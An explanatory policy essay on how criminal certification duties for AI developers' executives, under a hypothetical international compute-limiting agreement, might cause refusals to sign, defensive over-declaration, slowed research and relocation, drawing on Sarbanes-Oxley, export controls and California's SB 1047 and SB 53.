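# Side effects of criminal certification duties on AI developers and where training is done

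## What a criminal certification duty is and what its critics fear

A criminal certification duty requires a named executive to certify that a company's statements to a regulator are true, and makes it a crime to do so knowing that they are false. American company law has included such a duty since 2002, when Congress began requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. An international agreement that limits AI training could impose the same duty. One executive at each AI developer, the signer, would certify what the developer reports under the agreement, and could go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report.

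### Training runs, limits and declarations

Developers train an AI model by running a large computation that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. Frontier training means the largest runs, which produce the most capable models. Engineers measure a run in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 operations.

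The number of operations used to train an AI system serves as a stand-in for how dangerous the system is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before the run. Developers can estimate operations in advance, so a computing limit is a number of operations above which an agreement's rules begin to apply. Above it, a developer may owe a declaration, a report about a training run or about the developer's computing capacity, to a verifier, the national or international body that receives and checks such reports. A reportable run is one above the limit at which the agreement requires a declaration. A near-limit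 run is below that limit but within a factor of ten of it.

The line between the two is a number, but it can be unclear which side a run falls on. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a "training run" includes later fine-tuning of a finished model, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large searches in which engineers train many variants to find good settings. The draft also counts operations in two ways and takes the higher figure. An engineer who launches forty related experiments may honestly be unsure whether they count as forty small runs or one reportable run, and under a certification duty the signer would have to certify an answer.

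### What the published treaty designs rely on

No international agreement that limits AI training is in force, so no executive certifies compliance with one today. The closest domestic attempt was a perjury clause that legislators removed from a 2024 California bill before passing it. So far there are only a few designs by researchers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Before such a run begins, the state where it takes place must report it to a central technical body, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must approve it in writing. States have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia processor for AI work), and must update the register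 at least every 90 days. The draft also provides for interviews with researchers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, and protects whistleblowers who report, among other things, the "falsification of declarations".

Its articles on training, chips, research and inspections require written approval of a training run only from inspectors, and they do not require executives to certify anything. The duties fall on states, and each state sets its own penalties for forbidden research. A certification duty would fit in the domestic law a state uses to make its companies comply, like the statute Congress passed in 1998 to bind American firms to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

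Other designs put more weight on hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checking: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record power use and the like, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, both by testing the chip uses a developer has declared and by looking for undeclared ones, and that several layers together would reinforce one another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden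 run. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, from satellite images to customs data. Neither their ten methods nor the six layers include a personal attestation.

The omission makes sense because Wasil and colleagues define a verification method as one that can directly detect a violation somebody is trying to hide, and a signature detects nothing. Scher and Thiergart treat governments as the likely cheats. A certification duty would be nearly useless against them, because a state that runs a secret project will not prosecute the executive who lied on its behalf. The duty can work only where a developer deceives its own government as well as the verifier, or where prosecutors are independent enough to act against a project the government favours. A drafter who worries most about state cheating would do better to work on other measures.

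### Why have the duty at all

The strongest reason is that the hardware is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip-based layers until engineers make substantial progress on many research problems. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before then would rely on declarations and people.

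Whistleblowers are a less reliable check than they seem. According to Baker and colleagues, a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A certification duty could raise that number. A signer who faces prison has a strong reason to collect signed assurances, called sub-certifications, from the managers who know what the chips were doing before signing anything. Concealing a run would then require several people to sign a false statement, and any of them might decide to report it instead.

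When a government fines a company, the shareholders bear the loss, and a developer that expects to earn billions from a forbidden model may treat the fine as a cost of the project. An executive cannot pass a prison term on to shareholders. The duty also needs no new chips or sensors, so a legislature can enact it as soon as there are declarations to attach it to. These are arguments about incentives, however, and how executives would actually behave remains an open question.

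### The four objections

Critics worry first that careful executives may well refuse to sign, or resign when the duty arrives. Signing brings them no benefit, and the risk is entirely personal. The signer of an AI declaration cannot check the facts alone, because they are recorded in the logs of thousands of computing jobs that other people launched. If something turns out to be false, a prosecutor will read the old emails in hindsight and ask what the signer must have known. The people left to sign would be those least troubled by signing a false declaration, while the agreement needs signers who take that seriously.

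Critics also fear a flood of unnecessary declarations. A signer might go to prison for years over a missing declaration, while filing an unnecessary one takes only some staff time. Any competent lawyer will therefore advise filing when in doubt, and there is often doubt near the limit. Developers will then file defensive declarations, which the rules do not require and which serve only to protect the signer. Even if every developer behaves sensibly, the verifier will receive so many declarations that the few dangerous runs are hard to find. A dishonest developer could even file unnecessary declarations on purpose.

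Certification also harms research, though more slowly. If a signer wants sub-certifications, each team leader must vouch for the team's runs, and somebody has to review each run before it starts. Teams may shrink their experiments to stay well below the limit, or drop them. The burden would then reach work that the agreement was meant to leave alone, including AI safety research. Scher and colleagues, for instance, intend runs below 10^22 operations to go ahead with no oversight, but a company's nervous legal department could require reviews of those runs anyway.

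The most serious objection is that developers could relocate, openly moving their training or the whole company to a country that has not joined the agreement (a non-party). The verifier would then be unable to see the largest training runs, which are the reason for having an agreement. A harsh duty can then leave the countries that have joined (the parties) worse off than a mild one, since they lose both the research and the information. Treaty drafts include measures against non-parties, such as denying them AI chips, to try to address this. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists appear to have used a broader version of the argument to reverse a push for regulation in the US Congress, saying that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They also report that Beijing has retreated from its own stricter proposals.

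The predictions of refusal, flooding and slower research all assume that executives will fear punishment for honest mistakes. Their strength therefore depends largely on the mental state the offence requires, meaning what the signer must have known or intended for a false certification to be a crime. If only a deliberate lie counts, an honest signer faces little risk of conviction. Critics can reply that an investigation is ruinous even when it ends in acquittal, and that executives respond to the risk they perceive. Whether developers relocate depends instead on how the burden of the duty compares with the value of staying where the chips, staff and customers are.

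### Two bodies of evidence

No AI developer has worked under such a duty, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The most relevant examples are Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on company accounts, and export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Sarbanes-Oxley is closer in form, because executives can go to prison over the accounts they certify, while export controls are closer in subject, because they already cover advanced chips and technical know-how.

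Three sections of Sarbanes-Oxley matter here. Section 302, now in Title 15 (*Commerce and Trade*) of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that "based on the officer's knowledge" it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits none that would make it misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its figures are right. They certify that they evaluated these controls within the 90 days before the report, and that they have told the auditors of any significant weakness and of any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. A company cannot lessen the certification's legal force by reincorporating abroad.

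According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls each year and an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The U.S. Code exempts smaller companies and "emerging growth" companies from the auditor's attestation.

Section 906 supplies the criminal penalty. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a written statement by the same two officers must accompany each periodic report that contains financial statements. It certifies that the report "fully complies" with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. The phrase about the officer's knowledge, so prominent in section 302, does not appear in this statement. Knowledge enters through the penalties, which have two levels:

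| Offence under section 906 | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying while knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| "Willfully" certifying with the same knowledge | $5 million | 20 years |

A court may impose the fine, the prison term or both.

Export controls assign criminal risk differently. In the United States the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology with military uses, and the State Department licenses arms. The rules cover knowledge as well as objects. As Scher and colleagues explain, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person may need a licence even if nothing crosses a border, because the law treats the sharing as an export. For dual-use items, the applicant or an authorised agent signs the licence application, and the rules don't require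 the signer to hold a particular rank. For arms, the signer is an "empowered official", an employee with management authority whom the company authorises in writing to sign. The regulations give this official the right to question any proposed export and to refuse to sign without being penalised, a protection that sections 302 and 906 lack.

The main export offence is an act, such as shipping without a licence, but wilfully making a false statement in an arms licence application is also a crime. Under both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Arms Export Control Act, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

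In all the Sarbanes-Oxley evidence that follows, the effect of the criminal signature is hard to isolate, because Congress enacted it as part of a package. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) also introduced rules for the audit committees of company boards, the assessment of controls, the forfeiture of executives' bonuses after misconduct leads to corrected accounts, a new securities fraud offence, and a disciplinary system for audit firms, with penalties of up to $15 million for a firm's knowing misconduct. Most studies compare companies before and after 2002 in some way, so they measure the effect of the whole package. Every company that files these reports owes the section 906 statement, so none can serve as an untouched comparison. The exemption in section 404 helps only to isolate the effect of the auditor's attestation, since exempt companies still sign.

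The package's costs will usually overstate the cost of a signature alone, but they could also understate how reluctant AI executives would be to sign. A finance chief can rely on a system of tested controls when signing. An AI executive whose agreement provided no such system would have less to rely on and might refuse where the finance chief did not. Evidence from export controls should also be discounted, because those controls forbid or delay sales. A firm that moves production abroad may be trying to recover lost customers rather than avoid prosecution.

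### The worked case

An invented agreement makes the objections easier to test. Ten developers operate in the countries that have joined it, and each names one signer. The computing limit is 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues and the same figure that a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used for reporting. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would reach the limit in about 73 days. Those chips would cost about $500 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025.

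| Class of run | Operations | Runs a year, each developer | Runs a year, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | above 10^26 | 6 | 60 |
| Near-limit | 10^25 to 10^26 | 60 | 600 |
| Smaller | below 10^25 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The verifier can examine 200 declarations a year. If developers declare only what the rules require, it receives 60 and can examine them all. If every signer insists on declaring the near-limit runs too, it receives 660 and can examine fewer than one in three. If frightened signers declared everything, it would receive 10,660 and could examine less than 2 per cent.

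## Choosing the wording of the offence

The wording of the offence strongly affects whether the verifier in the worked case receives 60 declarations a year or 660. A drafter has to decide what the signer must have known to be guilty, whether the signer certifies facts or forecasts, whether the certificate contains a phrase such as "to my knowledge", how long the developer has to correct mistakes, and whether the punishment is a fine or prison.

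An honest mistake is a good test of each choice. Suppose that one of the ten developers trains a model and its engineers count 9.2 × 10^25 operations, which makes it a near-limit run that needs no declaration. They have left out a reinforcement-learning stage of 1.5 × 10^25 operations that another team ran on a different cluster, so the true total is 1.07 × 10^26, just over the limit. At the end of the year the signer certifies a list of six reportable runs, believing it complete, when there were seven. Four months later an internal review finds the missing stage.

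### What the signer must have known

Criminal law offers four main options. A *knowing* offence requires the prosecutor to prove that the signer was aware the certificate was false. A *wilful* offence often also requires proof that the signer knew that signing it was unlawful. A *reckless* offence requires proof that the signer was aware of a serious risk that the certificate was false and signed anyway. If the offence requires no mental state, a false certificate is enough for guilt.

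| Mental state in the offence | Signer who believed the list | Signer who heard that the count might have gaps and did not ask | Signer who knew about the seventh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if also aware that signing was unlawful |
| Knowing | Not guilty | Usually not guilty | Guilty |
| Reckless | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| None | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

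If a false certificate is enough for a conviction, regardless of what the signer knew, nearly all of the critics' objections hold. Even a careful signer could be convicted for omitting a run, so some executives would refuse the job and the rest would declare every run that came anywhere near the limit. A developer that could train abroad would have one more reason to do so. Courts in some countries require proof of a mental state, such as knowledge, even when a criminal statute doesn't mention one, but few company lawyers would tell a client to rely on that.

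A recklessness standard has the advantage of catching signers who ignore signs of error. But anyone who certifies a count drawn from thousands of computing jobs knows that it may contain errors. A jury would decide how much doubt makes a signature criminal only after an error had come to light. Signers who cannot tell in advance how much doubt is too much will probably declare runs close to the limit as a precaution.

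An offence of knowingly signing a false certification protects honest signers, but it does little to deter an executive who deliberately avoids learning the facts. Knowledge is also hard to prove, as federal prosecutors found in 2005 when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried over a Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Knowledge is still the best criminal threshold for this duty, because a drafter can address deliberate ignorance elsewhere in the clause.

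Adding wilfulness to the offence makes little difference, because a certificate can carry a printed warning that knowingly signing a false one is a crime, and few signers could then claim not to have known. The word's meaning also varies from place to place. Under California's standard jury instruction on perjury, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), a person acts wilfully if they act "willingly or on purpose", even if they don't know the law. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley doubles the maximum prison term for wilful certification but does not define wilfulness. An agreement that each party must write into its own law should state the required mental state in plain words.

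### Facts, forecasts and "to my knowledge"

When an executive certifies that a training run used 1.07 × 10^26 operations, logs can show whether the statement is true on the day it is signed, whereas certifying that a model is safe is a forecast. If the forecast turns out wrong, the only question for a criminal court is whether the signer believed it at the time, and the evidence will be whatever doubts the company's researchers put in writing. A signer who must certify safety therefore has a reason to discourage staff from recording doubts, which would harm safety research.

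Under an agreement that limits computation, almost everything a signer certifies can be a fact. The main exception is the estimate that a developer files before a run begins, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires. For that estimate, the signer can certify that the figure is the one the engineers produced, and can certify the final count once the run is over. The agreement should also supply a counting method, so that the signer doesn't have to guess whether forty related experiments make up one run.

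Adding a phrase such as "to my knowledge" can change whether a statement is perjury. Under section 125 of the California Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. In *People v. Bass* (1959), the California Court of Appeal upheld the perjury conviction of a man who had testified that a doctor gave him a prescription for narcotics. He claimed that he had been drunk and had relied on what the prescription form showed. The court distinguished his case from an honest mistake. It thought he had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury. An executive who certifies without qualification that a list is complete, with no idea whether it is, would run a similar risk. The qualifier removes that risk as long as it is true.

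If the certification is qualified by "to the best of my knowledge", an executive who has asked nobody can truthfully sign that the list is complete. They would then have no reason to collect sub-certifications, the part of the duty that makes a training run hard to hide. The qualifier should therefore come with a list of inquiries that the signer must make first. Whether the signer made them is a simple fact that the signer knows.

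### Correcting errors, and fines against prison

A correction period lets a developer report its own mistake without penalty. If the offence requires no mental state, this is an honest signer's only protection. If the offence requires knowledge, an honest signer has committed no crime, but the period still gives the developer a reason to tell the verifier about the seventh run. It also gives prosecutors a reason not to open an investigation, which signers dread even when they expect an acquittal. Without a correction period, a correction still helps the defence in California, where the jury may treat it as evidence that the signer never meant to certify falsely.

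The period for correcting errors should start when the developer finds the error, since nobody can correct a mistake before noticing it. The right to correct should end once the verifier begins asking about the run. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could hide a run for years and then claim to have just discovered it when inspectors arrive.

Prison increases refusals and defensive declarations more than any fine would. A fine on the developer gives no individual a strong motive to check the list. A fine on the signer has an effect somewhere between the two, although the company may reimburse it unless the law forbids that. Cutting the maximum sentence from ten years to five would probably reassure few people, since much of the harm comes from arrest and trial. Narrowing the mental state required for the offence reassures signers more, because it removes the case against an honest one. It would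 be sensible to punish a knowing lie with prison and to fine the company for careless counting that it fails to correct.

### Two clauses and the same error

A broad clause might read:

> The chief executive shall certify each year that the developer has complied with this agreement and that its models present no unreasonable risk. Any person who signs a false certificate commits an offence and is liable to up to ten years in prison.

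A narrow clause might read:

> Each year the signer must certify that they have made the inquiries in Schedule A and that, to their knowledge, the attached list contains every training run above 10^26 operations that the developer completed that year, with operations counted by the method in Schedule B. A signer who signs knowing that the inquiries did not take place, or that the list omits such a run, commits an offence and is liable to up to five years in prison. No penalty applies to an error that the developer reports within 30 days of finding it and before the verifier opens an inquiry into the run, unless the signer knew of the error when signing.

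Under the broad clause, the signer who left out the seventh run was guilty from the moment of signing. When the internal review finds the missing stage four months later, reporting it would give the prosecutor evidence of the offence, so even an honest executive has a reason to hide the omission. The following year, the same executive will probably insist on declaring all 60 of the developer's near-limit runs. If the other nine signers hear about the case and do the same, the verifier will again receive 660 declarations and be able to examine only 200.

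Under the narrow clause, the signer has committed no crime. The developer reports the seventh run within 30 days, and the verifier has 61 declarations to examine instead of 60. The signer has little reason to declare near-limit runs the next year, but some reason to ask whether the count includes every cluster.

An executive who knew about the missing stage before signing is guilty under both clauses. One who heard that the count might have gaps and chose not to ask is harder to convict under the narrow clause, but if the inquiries described in the certificate never took place, the signer certainly knew that part was false. A manager can still deceive an honest signer at no personal risk, so a knowingly false sub-certification should be an offence on the same terms.

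The narrow clause cannot prevent an investigation, because a prosecutor who suspects that the signer knew will still read the emails. The critics' point about the burden of being investigated therefore applies whatever the wording.

### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as the limit in the worked case, and a June amendment confined it to those whose computing cost more than $100 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March version, which required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to build a weapon of mass destruction. If it could, it certified this under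 penalty of perjury; otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place and certify its compliance every year.

By June the annual certificate also had to be made under penalty of perjury. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required it to be signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior and submitted to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The officer had to certify forecasts as well as facts such as the results of capability tests. The certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model "possesses or may reasonably possess", and to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it.

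The June text also contained a correction period, but only for a developer that had wrongly exempted its model from the main duties. Such a developer had to report the error within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until it complied. The developer in the worked case finds its mistake four months after the end of the year, so it would have been at least three months too late.

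About 140 AI start-ups signed a letter by the start-up investor Y Combinator opposing the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the required certification an impossible task and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected that even leading researchers disagree about which protections are appropriate, so developers would have to swear that they had met a standard nobody could state.

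In his 1 July reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that perjury means lying intentionally, for example on a tax return or a driver's licence application, and does not cover good-faith mistakes or wrong predictions about a model.

He was right about the claim he was answering. Section 118 of the California Penal Code punishes a person who wilfully states as true something they know "to be false". Under the jury instruction, a defendant who actually believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if they were mistaken. The jury also cannot find a statement false on the word of a single witness, so one aggrieved employee's testimony would not be enough on its own. An executive who failed to foresee a misuse but said nothing untrue about it would not have committed perjury.

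The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better legal argument in a letter of 2 August. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire but unlikely one. Lawyers would therefore tell them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the list of little use to the state. Wiener's letter does not answer this second point, which concerns what lawyers advise rather than what courts decide. Section 125 also supports the critics, since an officer who swore to a forecast without qualification, while having no real view about it, would be exposed to prosecution. The bill reduced that exposure by requiring only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. An honest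 officer was therefore unlikely to be convicted, but the firm's prediction of padded certificates was sound.

The perjury clause had a political effect out of proportion to its legal risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among four subjects that opponents misrepresented, and concludes that some of these misconceptions influenced the amendments. Wiener removed the clause on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "certifications" became "statements" of compliance addressed to the Attorney General, and that the bill created no new criminal liability. Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply instead. Brookings doubted that the change made much practical difference, because prosecutors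 rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win.

The concession did not win over the leading opponents. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems. In a coalition letter of 27 August, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the signatories accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected to any regulation of model development. The California Legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The perjury clause had been removed six weeks earlier, so it can't have been what he rejected, though the alarm it caused may have hardened opposition early on.

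The bill's clause on the annual certificate indicated the required mental state only through the words "of perjury", which another code defined. Founders who read only the bill could not tell that an honest mistake was not perjury, and the senator had to explain this in a letter. A sentence in the clause saying so could have prevented some of the confusion and would have been harder to misrepresent.

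### What later laws and bills chose

California tried again with SB 53, which became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't require executives to sign anything under penalty of perjury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. Late amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

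That exemption is narrower than the defence to perjury, which requires only honest belief. Under a test like SB 53's, the developer with the missing reinforcement-learning stage would have to show that overlooking a second cluster was reasonable as well as honest. That is a fair requirement for a company facing a fine, but a poor basis for sending a person to prison.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also relies mainly on civil penalties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, large developers would undergo annual independent audits, and very large ones would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, and the summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this provision addresses.

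| Measure | Who answers for the statements | Maximum civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, text of June 2024 (vetoed in a later form) | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for later violations | Perjury, up to four years |
| SB 53 (law) | The developer | $1 million | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer and its outside auditors | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order | For wilful breach of an emergency order |

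SB 1047's fines rose with the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the smallest the bill covered, they would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The FRONTIER Act reserves criminal punishment for disobeying a particular order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. A developer that receives such an order knows what it must not do, and an honest counting error could hardly count as a wilful breach. An international agreement could similarly make it a crime to defy a verifier's written order to stop a run or hand over logs. Executives would have much less to fear from this offence than from one based on a general certificate.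 But the verifier can only issue an order about a run it already knows of, so an agreement meant to address hidden runs still needs an offence of knowingly submitting a false list.

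## Estimating whether executives will sign

An executive can put a rough price on signing by multiplying their estimate of the chance of facing a criminal charge in any given year by the dollar value of the harm a charge would do. That harm includes legal fees, lost earnings, damage to reputation and possibly years in prison. If it is worth $50 million, an executive who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 bears a risk worth $50,000 a year, and one who puts it at 1 in 50 bears a risk worth $1 million a year. Executives will sign if pay and insurance make up for the risk, and will otherwise turn the job down or leave it.

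The calculation is crude because most people dislike a small chance of ruin more than its average cost implies, so they would want more than these sums. Insurance can cover legal fees but not prison time. If a policy covered $10 million of the $50 million, the yearly price would fall only to $40,000 or $800,000. The perceived chance of being charged matters far more, since the two guesses, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 a year, differ by a factor of twenty. Among the ten signers in the worked case, the lower guess would mean about one charge a century, and the higher guess would mean one every five years.

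Either price is small for a developer. A reportable run in the worked case needs about $500 million of chips, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that. If money can overcome executives' reluctance to sign, that reluctance should mostly lead to higher pay and harder bargaining, and only rarely to an unfilled post. This is roughly what happened after Sarbanes-Oxley, though the evidence has gaps.

### The sworn statements of August 2002

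The clearest count of refusals comes from an order that slightly predates the law. In June 2002, after the collapse of Enron, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American share market regulator, told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their latest reports were materially truthful and complete, or explain why they couldn't. *Certification of Disclosure in Certain Exchange Act Reports* (Griffin, 2003), a letter to the SEC with an attached study by Griffin and David Lont, gives the early figures. Of 695 companies with a deadline of 14 August, 631 met it and 64 did not, many of them because they had an extension. Only 334 statements met the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day, and the rest needed more analysis or information.

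Most of that confusion cleared up within a week. On 20 August the SEC (2002) announced that its staff had finished checking and that the officers of 16 companies, about 2 per cent, had not certified their reports.

Most of the companies that couldn't certify were in visible trouble. WorldCom and Qwest, both under SEC investigation, filed explanatory statements instead, according to Computerworld's *Network vendor chiefs sign SEC statements*. Dynegy and Adelphia also failed to certify, as CNN/Money's *SEC certification* (2002) reported on the deadline. TruServe, a hardware cooperative, couldn't certify because its inventory controls were poor, and its executives said they could not vouch for past results, according to CNN/Money (2002).

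The refusal rate of 2 per cent is weak evidence that executives were willing to sign, because these officers were not free to decline. The Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results* reported that a company that filed nothing risked SEC sanctions up to referral for criminal prosecution. The permanent duty in section 906 put executives in a similar position. Its penalties apply only to people who sign, despite its title in the US Code, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021). But the Justice Department told Joe Biden, then a senator, that it could use other criminal provisions against executives who failed to certify, according to Biden (2003), *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*. A reluctant executive could therefore avoid signing safely only by leaving the job or never taking it, so recruitment and turnover are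 a better test of reluctance than the number of missing signatures.

### Finance chiefs after the law

In 2003, John Wilson, who ran a search firm for finance chiefs, said that candidates were hesitating over good jobs despite a weak market, and that more of them were having lawyers review their contracts. "Personal liability always trumps a bad market," he said. Tom Malone, a software executive, expected finance chiefs to ask for more in return for the risk, mainly better severance terms. As a recruiter, Wilson had some interest in playing up the risks of the jobs he filled. Both men mostly described bargaining over terms, and neither named a company that had failed to find a finance chief.

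Keith Gorman had worked at the hospital company Universal Health Services for 16 years and was its finance chief. Auditors ask management for a letter saying that, to the best of its knowledge, the accounts are accurate. Gorman reportedly told the auditor, KPMG, that he would sign the letter but was relying on KPMG to make sure that the accounting treatment followed the rules. The company fired him in February 2003. His case shows what can happen to an executive who is candid about relying on others' work, although he did not refuse to sign and the letter was not the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. An AI developer's signer would depend just as heavily on engineers' counts. If a company can dismiss a signer for admitting that, cautious executives will leave or keep quiet.

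Denton Collins and three co-authors compared 167 companies that had corrected their earnings downwards before the law with 196 that did so afterwards, according to strategy+business' *CFO Turnover in the Era of Accountability*. In both periods, companies that corrected their earnings were more likely than others to dismiss their finance chief. Juan Manuel Sanchez, one of the co-authors, said there was "little evidence" that the law had changed turnover rates, according to the University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds*. However, finance chiefs who lost their posts after 2002 had more trouble finding comparable work than those who had lost them earlier, and some found none.

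That finding gives executives a reason to hesitate before signing even where no prosecutor is involved, because a corrected figure can end a career. But it is weak evidence on refusal, since the study followed people whom companies pushed out, not people who declined to serve. Another study, by Jeffrey Burks, points the other way on turnover. Excluding obvious frauds by top managers, he found that corrections led to the departure of finance chiefs after the law but not before it.

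A risk premium for signing would most naturally appear in executives' pay. The most relevant study, *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley Act on CFO Compensation and Rank* (Erhemjamts, Gupta and Tumennasan, 2009), uses data on companies in the S&P 1500 share index. The finance chief was among the five best-paid executives at 54 per cent of them in 1994, 69 per cent in 2000 and 93 per cent in 2006. Finance chiefs' pay was still higher after the law when the study controlled for company size, share returns and the general trend.

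But much of the rise came too early for the law to explain it. The share in the top five had already grown by 15 percentage points before 2001. Average total pay, in 1982 dollars, rose from $515,000 in 1994 to a peak of $1.2 million in 2000, then fell to $863,000 by 2006. The jump in the top-five share from 83 to 93 per cent in the final year may also be partly due to a change in SEC disclosure rules, which began to require companies to report the finance chief's pay whatever its rank. Finance chiefs may well have earned a premium for signing, but it can't be separated from the effects of the stock-market boom and the growing importance of the job using these figures.

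In 2006 prices, $863,000 in 1982 dollars is about $1.75 million. A risk worth $50,000 a year is 3 per cent of that, which an ordinary pay rise would cover, but a risk worth $1 million is more than half. If finance chiefs had believed the odds were 1 in 50, the effect on pay would have been hard to miss.

### Sub-certification

Finance chiefs also reduced the risk by requiring sub-certifications, letters in which managers vouch for the figures they submit. Before each quarterly close, John Adamovich of Pall Corp. received 225 of these letters from managers at 75 locations in 30 countries. Rick Allen of J.D. Edwards, a software company, collected about 75, and the finance chief of the smaller Cornell Companies reviewed eight.

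Letters from managers protect the executive who signs the certification in two ways. They may reveal a problem in time to fix it, and if nobody mentions the problem, they are evidence that the executive asked and received a false answer. Both protections depend on who signs the letters, and letters that nobody reads would help the executive very little in court. Richard Rubin, a securities lawyer, warned at the time that each letter must come from a manager who knows the work, that somebody must read it, and that the senior executive still has to resolve any exceptions listed in it.

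In the worked case, each developer completes 66 runs a year above 10^25 operations. One letter per run would mean fewer letters in a year than Pall collected in one quarter. Including every smaller run would raise the total to 1,066. The sensible scheme is one letter per team per quarter, covering all its runs and listing anything the team leader is unsure about.

The fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, gives some reason to doubt that such letters will expose wrongdoing. It lasted about six years, and more than a dozen former finance executives agreed to plead guilty. Most of the former finance chiefs said they felt unable to report it or even to leave. Most of the fraud predates the law, so the case is not a fair test of sub-certification, but it weakens the hope that someone in a large conspiracy will soon report it. The group stayed together out of loyalty and fear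 until investigators arrived, when one member secretly recorded the chief executive for the FBI.

### Directors' pay, insurance and seats

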